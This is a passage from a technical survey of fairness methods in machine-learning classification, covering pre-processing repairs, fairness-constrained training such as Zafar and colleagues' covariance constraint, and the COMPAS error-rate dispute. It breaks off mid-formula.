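The overall gap is 22 points. Women have a lower chance than men in each programme, but they also apply mostly to the programme that is harder to enter. To separate the two effects, Žliobaitė and colleagues average the men's and women's rates within each programme and treat the results, 20 and 40 percent, as the rates that should have applied to everybody. The university would then have admitted 24 percent of women and 36 percent of men. This 12-point difference is explainable discrimination, and the remaining 10 points are what they call bad discrimination. With P*(e) for the corrected rate in programme e, the explainable part is

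Σₑ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(e)

Removing all 22 points would discriminate against men. If the university admitted men at the corrected rates, it could raise women's overall rate to the same 36 percent only by favouring women within the programmes, for example by admitting 32 percent of the women who apply to medicine and 52 percent of those who apply to computer science.

The university admitted 17 percent of all applicants to medicine and 43 percent to computer science. Using those rates instead of the simple average would raise the explainable part to 15.6 points. But medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants were women and the university discriminated against them, so the calculation would attribute some of the effect of that discrimination to high standards.

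Local massaging splits the records by the explanatory attribute and relabels borderline cases within each part until both sexes have the corrected rate. Local preferential sampling instead resamples the records within each part. In tests on Census Income, ordinary massaging closed the overall gap between the sexes but reversed it among people with the same marital status. The local methods reduced the unexplained gap to nearly zero for almost every explanatory attribute and lowered accuracy by at most 5 percent. They worked less well on a Dutch census file, where sex was only weakly linked to the other attributes.

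No formula can determine which explanations are legitimate. Women in the Census Income file worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, which seems a fair reason for some difference in pay. The attribute "relationship" explains much more of the gap, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely restates a person's sex. Even the choice of programme would be a poor justification if teachers had steered girls away from computer science. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the decision about which explanations are legitimate to the law or to experts in the field, and they assume that the historical bias acted only through sex itself. An investigator choosing a context for a discriminatory rule has to make a similar judgement.

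### Repairing features and learning new ones

The steady-job example is a reason to edit the features, since they can be a source of disparity even when the labels aren't. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) does this by replacing each value of a feature with one based on its rank within the person's own group. If the median income is $60,000 in group 1 and $40,000 in group 2, applicants at the two medians might both receive a repaired income of $50,000. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) notes that the repair preserves the order of people within each group. A bank can therefore still prefer the richer applicants in each group, but income alone no longer helps predict which group someone belongs to.

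Several repaired features together may still reveal an applicant's group. *IFFair* (2025) describes the repair as equalizing marginal distributions, which means matching each feature separately. If high earners in group 1 tend to have large debts and high earners in group 2 tend to have small ones, that pattern remains after the repair, and a classifier can use it. The bank also needs to know a new applicant's group to repair their features, so two people with the same income can receive different decisions, which is disparate treatment under the technical definition.

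Zemel and colleagues (2013) went further in *Learning Fair Representations* and replaced the original features. Their algorithm learns a small set of prototypes, which act as typical applicants, and describes each person by how closely they resemble each prototype. It chooses the prototypes to meet three goals: the average resemblance to each prototype should be the same in both groups, the resemblances should preserve as much of the original information as possible, and they should predict the label.

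If the two groups' average resemblances match exactly, a score that is a fixed weighted sum of those resemblances has the same average in both groups, but decision rates can still differ. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.55, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of the first group and half of the second.

Equalizing decision rates can also remove useful information from the data. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* compared the share of positive labels before and after several edits. Reweighing and Feldman's repair left it unchanged. Learned representations reduced it from 24 to 9.5 percent on Census Income and from 53 to 3 percent on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, but raised it from 70 to 100 percent on German Credit. When every applicant is labeled as having good credit, the groups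 are equal, but the data can no longer help a bank choose among applicants.

### Decision trees and naive Bayes

An edit to the training data may not carry over to the classifier's decisions, so a designer can change the learning algorithm instead. *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) does this for decision trees. A tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they have a steady job, until they reach a leaf. Everyone in a leaf receives the majority label of the training records there. An ordinary algorithm picks the question whose answers best separate the labels, often by minimizing the Gini impurity. For a branch in which a share p of the labels is positive, this is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is 0 if all the labels are the same and 0.5 if they are evenly split.

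In the 200-applicant example, asking about steady jobs lowers the average impurity of the labels from 0.495 to 0.255. The impurity of the groups also falls, from 0.5 to 0.442, because the question partly separates group 1 from group 2. The modified criterion favours questions that separate the labels without separating the groups.

A second change, a form of post-processing, reverses the labels of some leaves after the tree is complete. For each leaf, the algorithm calculates how much accuracy and the discrimination score would fall if it reversed the label. In an example from 2013, reversing one leaf would lower discrimination by 10 points and accuracy by 10, while reversing another would lower discrimination by the same amount but accuracy by 30. The algorithm reverses the first leaf and repeats the process until the discrimination score is low enough.

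On Census Income, the modified questions alone did not reduce discrimination significantly. Kamiran and colleagues found this surprising and could not explain it. Relabelling leaves reduced the score from 16.65 points to zero with reasonably high accuracy. It also gives the designer more control than editing the training data, because the designer can check the score on separate records and keep relabelling until it reaches the target. How much accuracy is lost depends on how finely the tree divides people. The steady-job tree has only two leaves, so the most accurate way to equalize its decision rates is to refuse everyone, which lowers accuracy from 85 to 55 percent.

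Calders and Verwer (2010) modified naive Bayes, another common algorithm, in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. Naive Bayes scores each class by multiplying its overall share by the probability of each of a person's features within that class, as if the features were independent. The first variant changes the probability that a decision is positive. The second trains a separate model for each sex and balances the two. The third adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have received without discrimination. It estimates this label by expectation maximization, which alternates between guessing the hidden labels and refitting the model to the guesses.

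The hidden label is closest to what a designer wants to know, but it is not in the data, so estimates of it depend on the model's assumptions about how the discrimination happened. In Calders and Verwer's tests, the pair of balanced models worked best.

### The prejudice remover

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, added a penalty for unfairness to the loss of logistic regression. The penalty is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group tells one about the decision:

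Σ P(ŷ, z) × ln [P(ŷ | z) / P(ŷ)]

The sum covers every combination of decision ŷ and group z. If both groups have the same decision rate, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the penalty is 0. For the lender's decision rates of 62 and 28 percent, the mutual information is about 0.06. If the lender approved all of group 1 and none of group 2, it would be 0.69. Training minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss, η times the penalty, and a standard term that discourages large weights. The designer chooses η to set how strongly training favors parity.

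Kamishima and colleagues use each group's average score in place of its decision rate to keep the calculation manageable. The penalty is therefore a proxy, and groups with equal average scores can still have different decision rates, as in the earlier example with scores averaging 0.55.

They compared their method with Calders and Verwer's pair of balanced models on 16,281 of the Census Income records. The gap is the discrimination score in percentage points:

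| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.2% | 33.2 |
| Two balanced naive Bayes models | 81.3% | −0.2 |

Ordinary naive Bayes produced a much larger disparity than the 19 points in the labels, probably in part because it treats overlapping features such as "married" and "husband" as separate evidence. Balancing the two models removed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The prejudice remover came close to parity only at η = 30, where it was barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

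Kamishima and colleagues argue that their prejudice remover still has an advantage in how it treats individuals. Balancing the naive Bayes models raises the scores of all women in much the same way, whatever their ability to repay a loan. The prejudice remover can instead rely less on features closely tied to sex and more on other useful features. If there are no other useful features, it can reduce the gap only by making worse predictions. Both methods use each person's sex when making the decision.

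The prejudice remover also makes training harder. Adding its penalty to the logistic loss makes the objective non-convex, so the algorithm can get stuck in a local minimum, and on artificial data the results became unstable when η exceeded 200. Monnier, George and colleagues later extended the idea in *MIFair* to combinations of protected attributes and to more than two classes. Zafar and colleagues avoided the local minima by constraining a simpler quantity, the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary.

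## Constraining the decision boundary to equalize decision rates

A designer could try to make a classifier pass the 80 percent rule by writing the rule directly into its training as a constraint. In *Fairness Constraints* (first posted in 2015, published in 2017), Zafar and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the ratio of decision rates, like the number of errors, changes only when the decision boundary crosses a person. In the 200-applicant example, the ratio stays at 0.45 until the classifier approves one more applicant in group 2, and then it jumps to 0.47.

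The rule also makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, anything halfway between two permissible solutions is also permissible. Here, the lender could approve everyone by adding a large enough constant to every applicant's s, or no one by subtracting the same constant. Both classifiers give the two groups equal decision rates, but the classifier halfway between them is the original one, which approves 62 percent of one group and 28 percent of the other.

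### Covariance with distance from the boundary

Zafar and colleagues replace the ratio with the covariance between the protected attribute and the signed distance from the boundary:

covariance = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ

Here N is the number of people, z is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, and z̄ is the average of z, which is group 1's share of the population. For linear models, they use s itself as the distance. Splitting the sum by group gives

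covariance = z̄(1 − z̄) × (average s in group 1 − average s in group 2)

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two groups have the same average distance from the decision boundary. It serves as an easily optimized proxy for the decision rates.

When s is a weighted sum of features, its covariance with z is the sum of each feature's weight times that feature's covariance with z. The feature covariances are fixed, and the designer can calculate them before training. The total is therefore linear in the weights, and limiting it keeps the problem convex.

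The earlier formula was s = −2 + 0.5 × income − missed payments, with income in tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose people in group 1 earn $60,000 and have missed one payment on average, while people in group 2 average $40,000 and half a missed payment. Group 1's average s is higher by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with groups of equal size the covariance is 0.125. Halving the weight on income reduces it to zero. The income at the boundary then rises by $40,000 with each missed payment instead of $20,000. If group 1 had also missed fewer payments than group 2, the lender could reach zero covariance only by ignoring both features, penalizing high incomes or rewarding missed payments.

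Constrained logistic regression chooses the weights as follows:

minimize −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ ≤ c

The designer chooses the threshold c, and a smaller c means a stricter constraint. Because the problem is convex, the algorithm avoids the local minima that are a problem for the prejudice remover, and each solution lies on the Pareto frontier for training loss and covariance. The solution may not be Pareto optimal for accuracy and decision rates, which are what the designer cares about. The protected attribute appears only in the constraint, so the trained classifier does not need it to make decisions.

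The same constraint works for support vector machines, which separate the classes with the widest possible margin and can also use curved boundaries. For an attribute with several values, such as race, the designer adds one constraint for each value. In a longer journal version from 2019, Zafar and colleagues suggest that designers concerned about groups such as Black women can add a constraint for each combination of attribute values.

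They first tried the method on artificial data about 4,000 people, roughly half of them with positive labels. An unconstrained logistic regression was 87 percent accurate and had decision rates of 33 and 74 percent for the two groups. Adding the constraint rotated the boundary, which brought the rates to 50 and 51 percent and reduced accuracy to 74 percent. In a second dataset, where group and label were more closely related, the rates started at 21 and 87 percent. Equalizing them reduced accuracy to 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

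### Limiting the loss instead

When equal rates would cost more accuracy than a business can accept, the designer can reverse the problem and look for the smallest covariance available at a given price:

minimize |covariance|

subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

L is the training loss, θ the weights, θ* the weights of the unconstrained classifier, and γ the extra loss the business will tolerate, as a fraction of the original loss. Logistic regression normally has only one best set of weights, so γ = 0 returns the original classifier, although Zafar and colleagues write that it gives the greatest fairness possible with no loss in accuracy. A large γ is no more useful, because it can permit a classifier that gives everyone a score of 1/2, which has zero covariance and a loss of 0.69 per person. If the original loss was 0.35 per person, γ = 0.1 allows 0.385, but γ = 1 allows 0.70, enough for the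 algorithm to give everyone that score.

Zafar and colleagues offer this as a model of business necessity, but it is closer to the last step of a disparate-impact case, in which the plaintiff looks for a less harmful alternative. A low training loss can't establish business necessity if the labels are a poor measure of job performance.

A further version limits each person's loss separately, with Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*). A borrower who repaid and originally scored 0.73 has a loss of 0.31. If her γᵢ is 0, the new classifier can't lower her score. If it is 1, her score can fall to 0.53, which is still enough for approval. The formula doesn't protect an approved borrower who defaulted, because lowering that person's score reduces the loss. In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues therefore directly required certain people to stay on the approved side of the boundary. This protects only people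 in the training data, so a similar new applicant whom the original classifier would have approved could still be rejected.

### The Census Income and Bank experiments

Zafar and colleagues tested both formulations on Census Income and on Bank, a file about clients to whom a bank had marketed term deposits. They divided each file at random into 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, repeated this five times and averaged the results. The table shows the two files and the results of unconstrained logistic regression:

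| | Census Income | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45,222 | 41,188 |
| Positive label | Earns over $50,000 | Subscribed to a deposit |
| Favoured group | Men (31% positive) | Under 25 or over 60 (34% positive) |
| Other group | Women (11% positive) | Aged 25 to 60 (10% positive) |
| Decision rates | 26% and 8% | 25% and 6% |
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy if every prediction is negative | 75.2% | 88.7% |

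As c decreased, the gap in decision rates narrowed in both datasets and came close to zero at about the same value of c as the covariance did. Results on the test sets closely matched those on the training sets. On these data, at least, the covariance was a good proxy for the gap in decision rates.

The constrained classifiers performed about as well as the prejudice remover, slightly better on Census Income and slightly worse on Bank, without using anyone's group to make decisions. Preferential sampling did worst and never met the 80 percent rule. The 2019 version added a method that sets a separate approval threshold for each group, which had the best trade-off overall. To make the comparison more even, Zafar and colleagues let the constrained classifier use the protected attribute too. On Census Income, it then had 83.9 percent accuracy with a gap of 9 points. Separate thresholds had 84.0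 percent accuracy with a gap of 7 points, or 82.8 percent with a gap of 1 point.

The same constraint affected people differently in the two datasets. In Census Income, some men lost a positive prediction and some women gained one. In Bank, the classifiers reached parity only by taking positive predictions away from people under 25 and over 60, and nobody aged 25 to 60 gained one.

This happens because the favoured group is much smaller than the other. In the whole Bank file, cutting its rate of positive predictions from 25 to 6 percent would affect about 380 people, less than 1 percent of the clients. Raising the other group's rate from 6 to 25 percent would add about 7,450 positive predictions in a group with only 3,970 subscribers. An algorithm that minimizes the loss will therefore lower the favoured group's rate. The small loss of accuracy on Bank is weak evidence that parity requires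 little loss of accuracy in general, especially since the original classifier was only 2.4 points more accurate than predicting that nobody would subscribe.

The version that protects individuals prevented this outcome. Zafar and colleagues required everyone in the favoured group with a positive prediction to keep it, and the classifier then added people from both groups to the positive class. Accuracy was necessarily lower than with a limit on the total loss, because if at least 25 percent of the 25-to-60 group receive positive predictions, at least 5,800 of those predictions are wrong. Accuracy then can't exceed 86 percent, which is lower than the accuracy of predicting that nobody subscribes.

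Zafar and colleagues also applied the constraint to race in Census Income, using five categories. The groups' decision rates became nearly equal, except for "Other". That group contained only 353 people, too few to estimate its covariance well.

### Zero covariance with unequal decision rates

According to Zafar and colleagues, equal decision rates imply a covariance of about zero in a large enough sample, but the converse is false. In fact, neither implies the other. Suppose the 200 applicants are at these distances from the boundary:

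| | Approved | Refused | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 62 people at +1 | 38 people at −1 | 0.24 |
| Group 2 | 28 people at +6 | 72 people at −2 | 0.24 |

The averages are equal, so the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies even the strictest constraint, c = 0. But the approval ratio is still 0.45. If the lender instead approved 45 people in each group and the four distances stayed the same, the decision rates would be equal but the averages would be −0.1 and 1.6. The covariance would then be −0.425, so any c below 0.425 would rule out this classifier despite its equal decision rates.

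The 2019 paper gives a smaller example, in which one woman far on the approved side offsets five women barely on the refused side. The covariance is zero, although the classifier approves half the men and only 17 percent of the women. Zafar and colleagues attribute this to an outlier, which a designer might remove before training. But the 28 approved people in the table are people the classifier is more confident about, not outliers.

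Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, identified a related weakness. Adding a constant to everyone's s raises both groups' averages equally, so it does not affect the constraint. If the lender in the table adds 1.5 to every s, it approves all 100 people in group 1 and still only 28 in group 2. The covariance remains zero while the gap grows from 34 points to 72. Adding 2.5 instead would approve everyone and close the gap. The ordinary loss helps determine the constant, but it measures only fit to the labels and does not account for parity.

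The problem is worse for flexible classifiers, because they can move a few people much further from the boundary, which balances the averages but leaves nearly all the decisions unchanged. Lohaus and colleagues showed this with 1,000 training records from Census Income. Tightening the fairness threshold had no effect on the gap in decision rates unless they forced the model to be simple.

Lohaus and colleagues then compared several methods on six datasets, aiming for perfect parity each time. On Census Income and a Dutch census file, the covariance constraint gave reasonable results with a linear model but poor ones with a flexible model. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it made little difference with either model. The comparison put the constraint at some disadvantage, because they chose the models' other settings for accuracy alone. When they chose the settings for fairness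 as well, the constrained classifiers tended to become fairer. They object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings made the classifiers fairer.

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, adds a convex fairness penalty to the loss and adjusts its weight λ. Raising λ from a small value to a large one shifts the higher decision rate from one group to the other. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the actual gap in decision rates changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero at some value in between. SearchFair finds that value by binary search, measuring the actual decision rates at each step. It reached gaps close to zero on all six datasets, and only a method that solves a non-convex problem matched it.

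On Census Income, however, every method that came close to parity gave nearly everyone the same prediction. Zafar and colleagues avoided this on the same data when they tested separate thresholds for men and women, which kept accuracy at 82.8 percent with a gap of 1 point. But those thresholds required knowing each person's sex, which Lohaus and colleagues had removed from the features.

### Better proxies

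In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trace the weakness to people far from the boundary. A decision rate counts each approved person as 1 and each refused person as 0. The covariance counts them by their distance from the boundary instead, so in the table above an approved person in group 2 counts six times as much as one in group 1. Yao and colleagues call the difference between the real gap and its proxy the surrogate-fairness gap. With an unbounded proxy such as distance, this difference can be arbitrarily large, and the results can vary widely between samples.

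They propose replacing the distance with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. With the ordinary logistic curve, the people in the table average 0.56 in group 1 and 0.37 in group 2. The proxy gap is now 19 points, while the real gap is 34 and the covariance was zero. A steeper curve would come closer to the real gap. On three real datasets, their methods improved fairness and stability, with accuracy comparable to the alternatives. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) also found that the linear proxy misrepresents the real gap on artificial data, and proposed a different curve that levels off at large distances. Both curves lose the convexity that made the covariance attractive.

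### When the proxy leads to the best classifier

A more favourable result for the covariance appeared in November 2026. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, studied when a proxy is Fisher consistent. This means that, with unlimited data and a free choice of classifier, minimizing the proxy objective leads to the same decisions as minimizing the real one. For decision rates, their real objective amounts to

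½ × error rate + λ z̄(1 − z̄) × (group 1's decision rate − group 2's)

where group 1 is the favoured group and λ sets the price of the gap. The best classifier that does not use group membership approves a person with features x when

P(would repay | x) > ½ + λ [P(group 1 | x) − z̄]

Suppose λ is 0.4 and the groups are of equal size. Someone whose features suggest an 80 percent chance of belonging to group 1 needs a repayment probability above 0.62, while someone with a 20 percent chance needs one above 0.38.

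The proxy objective is the average logistic loss plus λ times the covariance. For people with features x, its minimum is at the score

P(would repay | x) − λ [P(group 1 | x) − z̄]

This score exceeds ½ exactly when the best classifier would approve, so the two objectives lead to the same decisions. Song and colleagues generalize the result to other convex losses. Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the loss for positive and negative labels, and let −λg₁ and −λg₂ be the fairness terms for the two groups. If the combined objective is strictly convex and bounded below, Fisher consistency depends only on the slopes at the boundary, where s = 0:

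ℓ₊′ < ℓ₋′

ℓ₊′ − ℓ₋′ = g₁′ − g₂′

½(ℓ₊′ + ℓ₋′) = λ [z̄g₁′ + (1 − z̄)g₂′]

For logistic loss and covariance, the slopes are −½ and ½ for the labels, and z̄ − 1 and z̄ for the groups. Both sides of the second condition then equal −1, and both sides of the third equal 0. The second condition gives λ the same meaning in the proxy objective as in the real one.

The result holds only if λ is small enough. For an applicant with a 10 percent chance of repaying and an 80 percent chance of being in group 1, λ = 0.4 gives a target score of 0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02. Since no score can be negative, the algorithm can keep improving the objective by moving this applicant's s towards minus infinity. This doesn't happen if λ is below 0.1/0.3, about 0.33. A single applicant who is very unlikely to repay and probably belongs to group 1 can bring the limit close to zero.

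In a simulation with 20,000 records, Song and colleagues got the best results at the settings their theory prescribes. Performance fell sharply once λ exceeded its limit, 1.18 for those data. Their classifier received each person's true probabilities of having a positive label and of belonging to group 1, which no real lender knows.

The theory is compatible with the failures Lohaus and colleagues found. A bank has limited data and a restricted type of model, so it may not reach the minimum that the theory describes. Even at that minimum, the proxy gives the best classifier for a particular λ, and that classifier may not have equal decision rates. Setting c to zero amounts to choosing the λ at which the groups' average distances match, but their decision rates may match at a different λ. To find that λ, the designer has to measure the decision rates themselves, as SearchFair does.

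## Disparate mistreatment: comparing error rates instead of decision rates

Suppose the lender in the 200-applicant example acquired a perfect classifier, which approved exactly the 60 people in group 1 and the 30 people in group 2 who would repay. It would fail the 80 percent rule, because 30/60 is only 0.5. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, decision-rate parity would reduce its accuracy by at least 15 percentage points, to at most 85 percent, which is no better than the original classifier's accuracy. The lender would have to make at least 30 errors by refusing good borrowers in group 1, lending to people in group 2 who would default, or both. Requiring equal error rates would not reduce accuracy, because a perfect classifier's error rates are already zero in both groups.

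In 2016, several teams turned from decision rates to error rates, partly because they were dissatisfied with decision-rate parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two objections that Dwork and colleagues had made in 2012. The first is that parity doesn't ensure fairness. The lender could approve 45 good borrowers in group 1 and 45 people chosen at random in group 2, of whom only 13 or 14 would repay. The decision rates would match, but more than half of group 2's good borrowers would go without a loan. A lender with little data about group 2 might choose almost as badly by accident. The second objection is that parity can rule out even a perfect classifier.

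Dwork and colleagues want similar people to receive similar treatment, which requires a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand. Hardt and colleagues think such a measure is often hard to find, so they use the true label instead. For example, they compare people who would repay a loan with each other, whatever their group.

### The COMPAS dispute

The other reason was a public argument about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the scores from more than 100 factors, which do not include race. Courts use the scores to help make decisions such as whom to release before trial. A positive prediction here is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, so it is bad for the defendant.

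In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a positive prediction:

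| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scorers rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the two error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

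Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. The company preferred the measure in the last row, positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct. By that measure, COMPAS treated the races about equally. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also found no predictive bias by race when they reanalyzed the data. They tested for calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. For example, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) report in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* that 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. A judge can therefore interpret a 7 without considering the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that this is the view of Northpointe's customers, mainly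 judges, and that matters look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

The gap in error rates that ProPublica reported is fairly robust. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that a large gap remained when she raised the cutoff from 4, which some critics thought was too low, to 7. The gap also remained among defendants with few prior offences. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

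*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year cutoff only to people who had not reoffended, and so kept too many who had. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the predictive values. The paper reports little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did.

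Northpointe's evidence is also accurate, but calibration is a weak guarantee. A lender could give all 100 people in group 2 a score of 0.3 and then refuse them all. The scores would still be calibrated, since 30 of the 100 would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare such deliberate vagueness to redlining. They also show that COMPAS is not calibrated by sex, since women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, about as often as men with a score of 5.

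### Five error rates

Zafar and colleagues proposed disparate mistreatment, or unequal misclassification rates across groups, as a measure of unfairness when the labels are reliable. They had designed their covariance constraint for labels that record untrustworthy past decisions. With reliable labels, they argue, a difference in decision rates may be justified in a way that errors are not, and forcing the decision rates to be equal can discriminate against qualified people.

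There are five misclassification rates, which differ in whom they count in the denominator. The lender's original classifier, with its 30 errors, has these:

| Rate | Errors as a share of | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | everyone | 14% | 16% |
| False positive rate | people who would not repay | 20% | 10% |
| False negative rate | people who would repay | 10% | 30% |
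| False discovery rate | people approved | 13% | 25% |
| False omission rate | people refused | 16% | 13% |

In symbols, equal false negative rates mean P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = 1). The other four conditions differ only in any restriction they place on y or ŷ after the bar.

The lender's overall error rate is almost the same for both groups, but a good borrower in group 2 is three times as likely to be refused as one in group 1. The overall error rate suits cases where all mistakes are about equally bad. In lending, the false negative rate usually matters most, and in pretrial detention the false positive rate usually does, because each measures the risk of a mistake for someone who deserves the better outcome.

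The false discovery rate is more useful when acting on a positive prediction is burdensome. If the prediction leads to an arduous medical treatment, this rate is the share of treated patients who didn't need it. The false omission rate is the share of untreated patients who did need it. These two rates can show a different group to be worse off than the other error rates do. Refused applicants in group 1 are slightly more likely than those in group 2 to have been good borrowers, even though group 1's good borrowers are much less likely to be refused.

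The choice of which error rate to compare also depends on what the records contain. Police who search pedestrians for weapons know how many of the people they stopped were unarmed, which gives the false discovery rate. They don't know how many unarmed people they left alone, so they can't calculate the false positive rate. Similarly, a bank can't calculate the false negative rate of its past lending because it doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

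Hardt and colleagues defined two conditions. Equalized odds requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates, which is the same as avoiding disparate mistreatment on both the false positive and false negative rates. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, it protects people who would repay but does not constrain how people who would default are treated. Hardt and colleagues have in mind cases where the positive label is desirable. For COMPAS, where it is undesirable, the counterpart of equal opportunity is an equal false positive rate.

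All these conditions use only the group, the label and the decision. Hardt and colleagues call such conditions oblivious. They prove that two situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics, so that no comparison of error rates can tell them apart.

### Treatment, impact and mistreatment in six pedestrians

Zafar and colleagues use a small invented example to show how disparate mistreatment differs from the two older concepts. Three classifiers decide which of six pedestrians the police should stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. They can take into account a suspicious bulge in the person's clothing, proximity to a crime scene and, in two cases, sex:

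| | Bulge | Near crime scene | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

C1 does not use sex as an input. It makes the same decision about man 1 and woman 1, who have the same features, and likewise about man 2 and woman 2, so there is no disparate treatment. But it stops all the men and only two of the three women, which is disparate impact. There is also disparate mistreatment, because C1 catches both armed men but misses one of the two armed women, so its false negative rate is 0 for men and 0.5 for women.

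C2 stops two men and two women, which removes the disparate impact. It does so by stopping man 1 and letting woman 1 go, although their features are identical. Its errors are also unequal, because it makes no mistakes about the men but stops the only unarmed woman and misses an armed one.

C3 also stops two men and two women, and its error rates are the same for both sexes. In each group, it stops the one unarmed person and misses one of the two armed people. It still involves disparate treatment, because it stops woman 2 but not man 2.

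C3, the classifier without disparate mistreatment, is also the least accurate. It is wrong about four of the six people, while C1 is wrong about three and C2 about two. Error rates can be equal across groups and still be high. A better rule exists in this example. If the police stopped only people who have a bulge in their clothing and are near a crime scene, they would stop man 1 and woman 1. That rule ignores sex, stops one person in three from each group, misses one of the two armed people in each, stops nobody who is unarmed, and is wrong about only two people. It can satisfy all three conditions and still be useful partly because two-thirds of both the men and the women are armed, whereas the groups' base rates in Broward County were not equal.

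### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed arithmetically that the COMPAS dispute was unavoidable. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported base rates in Broward County of 52 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Suppose a classifier has a false negative rate of 0.35 and a PPV of 0.65 for both groups.

Of 100 people in the group with the higher base rate, 52 reoffend, and the classifier flags 65 percent of them, or 33.8. Since these make up 65 percent of everyone it flags, it must flag 52 people in all, including 18.2 who do not reoffend. There are 48 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 18.2/48, about 0.38. In the other group, the classifier flags 25.35 of the 39 reoffenders and 13.65 of the other 61 people, and the false positive rate is about 0.22. The general formula, with p for the base rate and FPR and FNR for the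 false positive and false negative rates, is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them. Their false positive rates must then differ too, unless the PPV is 1, meaning the classifier never flags anyone wrongly.

A designer can choose which of the three quantities to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that keeping the PPV equal while lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to match white defendants' would raise their false negative rate to about 0.7, so the program would miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She suggests that letting the PPV differ may be better, at least in some cases. In the example above, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.30 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups would have a PPV of 0.70 in one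 group and 0.58 in the other, so a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret a "high risk" label.

She also worked out what unequal error rates would do to sentences. Suppose a court gives everyone the minimum penalty unless the program flags them, in which case they get the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties is

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

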